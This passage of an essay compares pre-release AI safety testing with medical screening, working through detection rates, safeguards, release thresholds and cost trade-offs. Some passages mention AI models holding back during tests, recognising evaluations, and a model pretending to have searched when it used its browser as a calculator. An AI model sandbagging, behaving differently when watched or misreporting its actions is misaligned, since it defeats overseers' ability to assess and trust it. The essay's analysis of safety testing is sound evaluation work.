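| 1 in 1,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A clean result is good evidence that failures aren't common, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones. The developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 174. Even that claim holds only if the test requests are independent and resemble what users will ask.

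Skilled testers who adapt their approach to the model can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose they can draw out harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they draw out none from a model, the odds that it is dangerous drop to a ninth of what they were before testing.

Kaur chose those percentages for illustration, but testers could measure the first one by trying their methods on a model known to have the ability, called a positive control. Kaur says that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. The measured detection rate would be too high if the model under test, unlike the control, held back.

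Developers find the tests acceptable, since they run them voluntarily, but Hugging Face had no chance to refuse. AI testing therefore only partly meets the 1968 principle of an acceptable test and fails the 2008 criterion of informed choice. Equity is harder to apply to AI testing. Developers give their strongest cybersecurity models only to approved users, so small organisations may be the last to find and fix their security weaknesses.

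### Safeguards, restricted access and delay

The treatments available to AI developers are added safeguards, restricted access and a delayed release.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) explains how developers could choose between these measures if they tested each model with and without its safeguards. A model that has dangerous abilities but consistently refuses dangerous requests may be safe to offer from the company's own servers, with restrictions. A model that has the abilities and doesn't refuse needs stronger safeguards before any release. If a model has no dangerous abilities, its failures to refuse may not matter.

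Developers lose most of these options when they release a model's weights publicly. They can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded, and Barnett and Thiergart add that attackers can then draw out its abilities by essentially the same means as testers.

It is also uncertain how well the treatments work on other models. *Model Medicine* points out that researchers can copy an AI "patient", treat one copy and leave the other alone. This lets them measure very precisely how a safeguard changes the model's behaviour. But refusals are a surrogate endpoint, like the stage of a tumour at diagnosis. After a refusal, an attacker may give up, find a way around the safeguard or turn to another company's model.

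Delaying a release helps if the developer uses the time to build better safeguards, or if software companies use it to fix weaknesses. It helps much less if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. But unlike removing a prostate, delaying a release is reversible. The company can still release the model later, although it and its customers lose something by waiting.

The treatments are fairly gentle, but nobody has shown that they reduce harm. The largest developers have the staff and computers to carry them out, which partly satisfies the requirements for facilities and an integrated programme. But these developers can be slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI was in July.

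### Which models need treatment

PSA testing led to so much needless surgery partly because doctors couldn't agree on which men to treat. METR found that a dozen AI companies do write their policies in advance, but each company sets its own thresholds and usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

Ziosi and colleagues also question the use of such thresholds. Safety standards in other industries are based on the probability and severity of harm, whereas AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do. The companies' approach is like operating on every man with prostate cancer, whether or not his tumour is likely to spread. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers missed, later improvements and ways around the safeguards. A margin is sensible when so much is unknown, but nobody can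 say how wide it should be without knowing the natural history of the risk.

Views also differ on what to do when the evidence is unclear. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who wants tests that could convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. After an unclear result, a company may release a model if governments have to prove danger, but not if companies have to prove safety.

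Companies have sometimes acted voluntarily on unclear evidence. Anthropic called its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). But OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior rather than because it had crossed an ability threshold. The companies' written policies therefore cover part of the decision, and AI testing partly meets this principle.

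### Checking the predictions afterwards

An experiment by OpenAI researchers comes closest to the planned evaluation that the 2008 criteria require. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the new model's rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates.

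The rates of some kinds of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Across several releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these changes. Where the researchers could compare it with an older method based on deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and the older method 54%.

For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst prediction was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

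The method is also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers also measured bad replies, not attacks or deaths. Still, they made testable predictions and published the errors, so outsiders can judge how far to trust future predictions.

Wilson and Jungner wanted screening to be a continuing process. Ziosi and colleagues report that monitoring of AI models after release is still largely voluntary and fragmented. UK AISI suggests testing a model again when it gains new tools or when outside research makes it more capable, because the original result may no longer apply. Developers already test each new model, but repeat tests of the same model would come closer to what Wilson and Jungner wanted.

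Quality assurance is also patchy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports with STREAM, a new standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Kaur reviewed nine public developer documents and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Outside assessors don't always solve the problem. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication.

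Running the tests costs little compared with the harm they are meant to prevent, but the cost of acting on the results is unclear because OpenAI has not given a figure for the cost of its pauses. AI testing therefore only partly meets the principle of reasonable cost.

### A worked release decision

An illustrative example shows how these uncertainties affect a decision. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs society 1,000 units, while delaying any model costs 100 and removes the danger. The test is free, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous before anyone tests it, the average costs are:

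- releasing without a test: 1,000p
- delaying every model: 100
- testing, and delaying only if the result is positive: p × (0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100) + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 100 = 20 + 350p

| Chance of danger before testing | Release | Test and obey the result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 23.5 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| 30% | 300 | 125 | 100 |

Testing is the best policy only when the chance that a model is dangerous, before any test, is between about 3% and 23%. Delaying the model is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. If the prior chance is 1%, a positive result raises it to only 3.4%, still below 10%, so the developer should ignore the test. If the prior chance is 30%, a negative result lowers it to 14%, still above 10%, so the developer should delay the model anyway.

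The range also depends on how much harm a delay does. If a delay does 10 units of harm instead of 100 and the prior chance of danger is 10%, delaying every model does 10 units of harm per model. Testing leads to an average of 32.5, almost all of it from the dangerous models that the test misses. With the smaller harm from delay, testing would be best only when the prior chance of danger is between about 0.3% and 2.6%.

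How well the treatment works matters just as much. If delay causes a loss of 100 but removes only half of the danger, testing at a 10% prior chance of danger leads to an expected loss of 90 instead of 55, and is barely better than releasing every model.

Kaur uses the same kind of reasoning to work out how large a test should be. Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as acceptable. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 requests and an acceptable one to half as many, the developer needs to see no harmful answers in 915 requests before release. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 10,000, the developer needs 92,097 requests.

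### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

A screening programme tests millions of people briefly, whereas developers can study a handful of models for months. *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* argues that mass screening is doomed to fail when the problem is rare, the results are uncertain and the screening itself leads to harm, and gives mammography and PSA testing as examples. Testing a few models avoids much of this difficulty because experts can investigate every positive result. But with so few models, testers have little chance to learn how often they are wrong, and one missed danger can affect a great many people.

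In AI, most of the harm falls on third parties, which is a reason for stricter rules than in medicine. If a company in the example expected to bear a tenth of the damage, it would lose 100 from a dangerous release, the same as from a delay, so it would gain nothing by delaying even a model it knew to be dangerous.

Medicine also has no counterpart to a model that recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the traditional tests and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of 9% for how often Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it seemed to be in an evaluation. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. But if it did, and this halved the sensitivity in the worked example, testing would be the best policy only between about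 6% and 12%. More realistic tests could reduce the problem, since GPT-5.2 found the simulated conversations much harder to tell from real ones than the traditional tests.

The danger also grows with each generation of models, so a long record of harmless releases is weak evidence about the next one. Within a few generations, a developer could move from the first row of the table to the last. This is a reason to test early and often, but also to trust a negative result less each time.

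Randomised trials settled several disputes about medical screening, but no government could release dangerous models at random to measure how many attacks follow. Supporters and critics of AI testing will therefore have to rely on weaker evidence than cancer researchers have.

Finally, the possible losses from release may be far larger than the losses from delay. The example in which delay loses little shows that this can favour holding every model back rather than testing. Testing would still help the developer decide when its safeguards were good enough to end the delay.

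### Testing despite its errors

The best argument for testing is that a positive result can be strong evidence. Most positive results in cancer screening are wrong, but a model that repeatedly breaks into a well-protected network is certainly able to do so. The developer can then restrict the model before criminals get it, and lift the restrictions later. Barnett and Thiergart are sceptical of relying on such tests, but think they can give policymakers shared evidence for new safety rules. If testing prevented even one major attack in many years, it could repay its entire cost.

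A critic could reply that a positive result proves only that the model has the ability, not that anyone would have used it, and that developers could put strong safeguards on every frontier model without running tests that sometimes injure outsiders. This is a good reason to stop treating models as safe until a test proves otherwise, but not to abandon testing. A developer who never tries to break its safeguards can't know whether they work, and blanket restrictions would also burden the users of harmless models.

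### Testing as false reassurance

The strongest argument that testing does net harm is that people act less cautiously after a negative result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how models behave in the real world. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety, even when a model scores highly on tests of dangerous abilities. A government that trusts companies' test reports may see no need for stricter rules, and the companies may relax their monitoring.

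In the worked example, when the prior chance that a model is dangerous is 10%, testing has an expected loss of 55 units, compared with 100 for releasing or delaying every model. If a negative result makes the company so careless that a dangerous model does 2,500 units of damage instead of 1,000, the expected loss from testing also rises to 100, which cancels the benefit. An attack that goes unnoticed for months could plausibly do that much more damage than one that staff stop in a day.

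Defenders of testing can answer that companies don't have to become less careful after a clean result. Companies can report the highest rate of harm consistent with that result, as Kaur recommends, and keep monitoring the model whatever the result. Medical trials haven't shown that false reassurance measurably raises deaths, but this is weak comfort because AI testing has no control group to reveal such harm.

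Whether testing is worthwhile also depends on what a company would do without it. At a 30% chance of danger, the expected loss from testing is 125, which is worse than the 100 from delaying every model but far better than the 300 from releasing every model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after declaring it Critical, so it seems unlikely that companies would delay every model if they stopped testing. A government with the power to hold models back could realistically choose delay, however, and a negative test result could persuade it to allow a release that it should have stopped.
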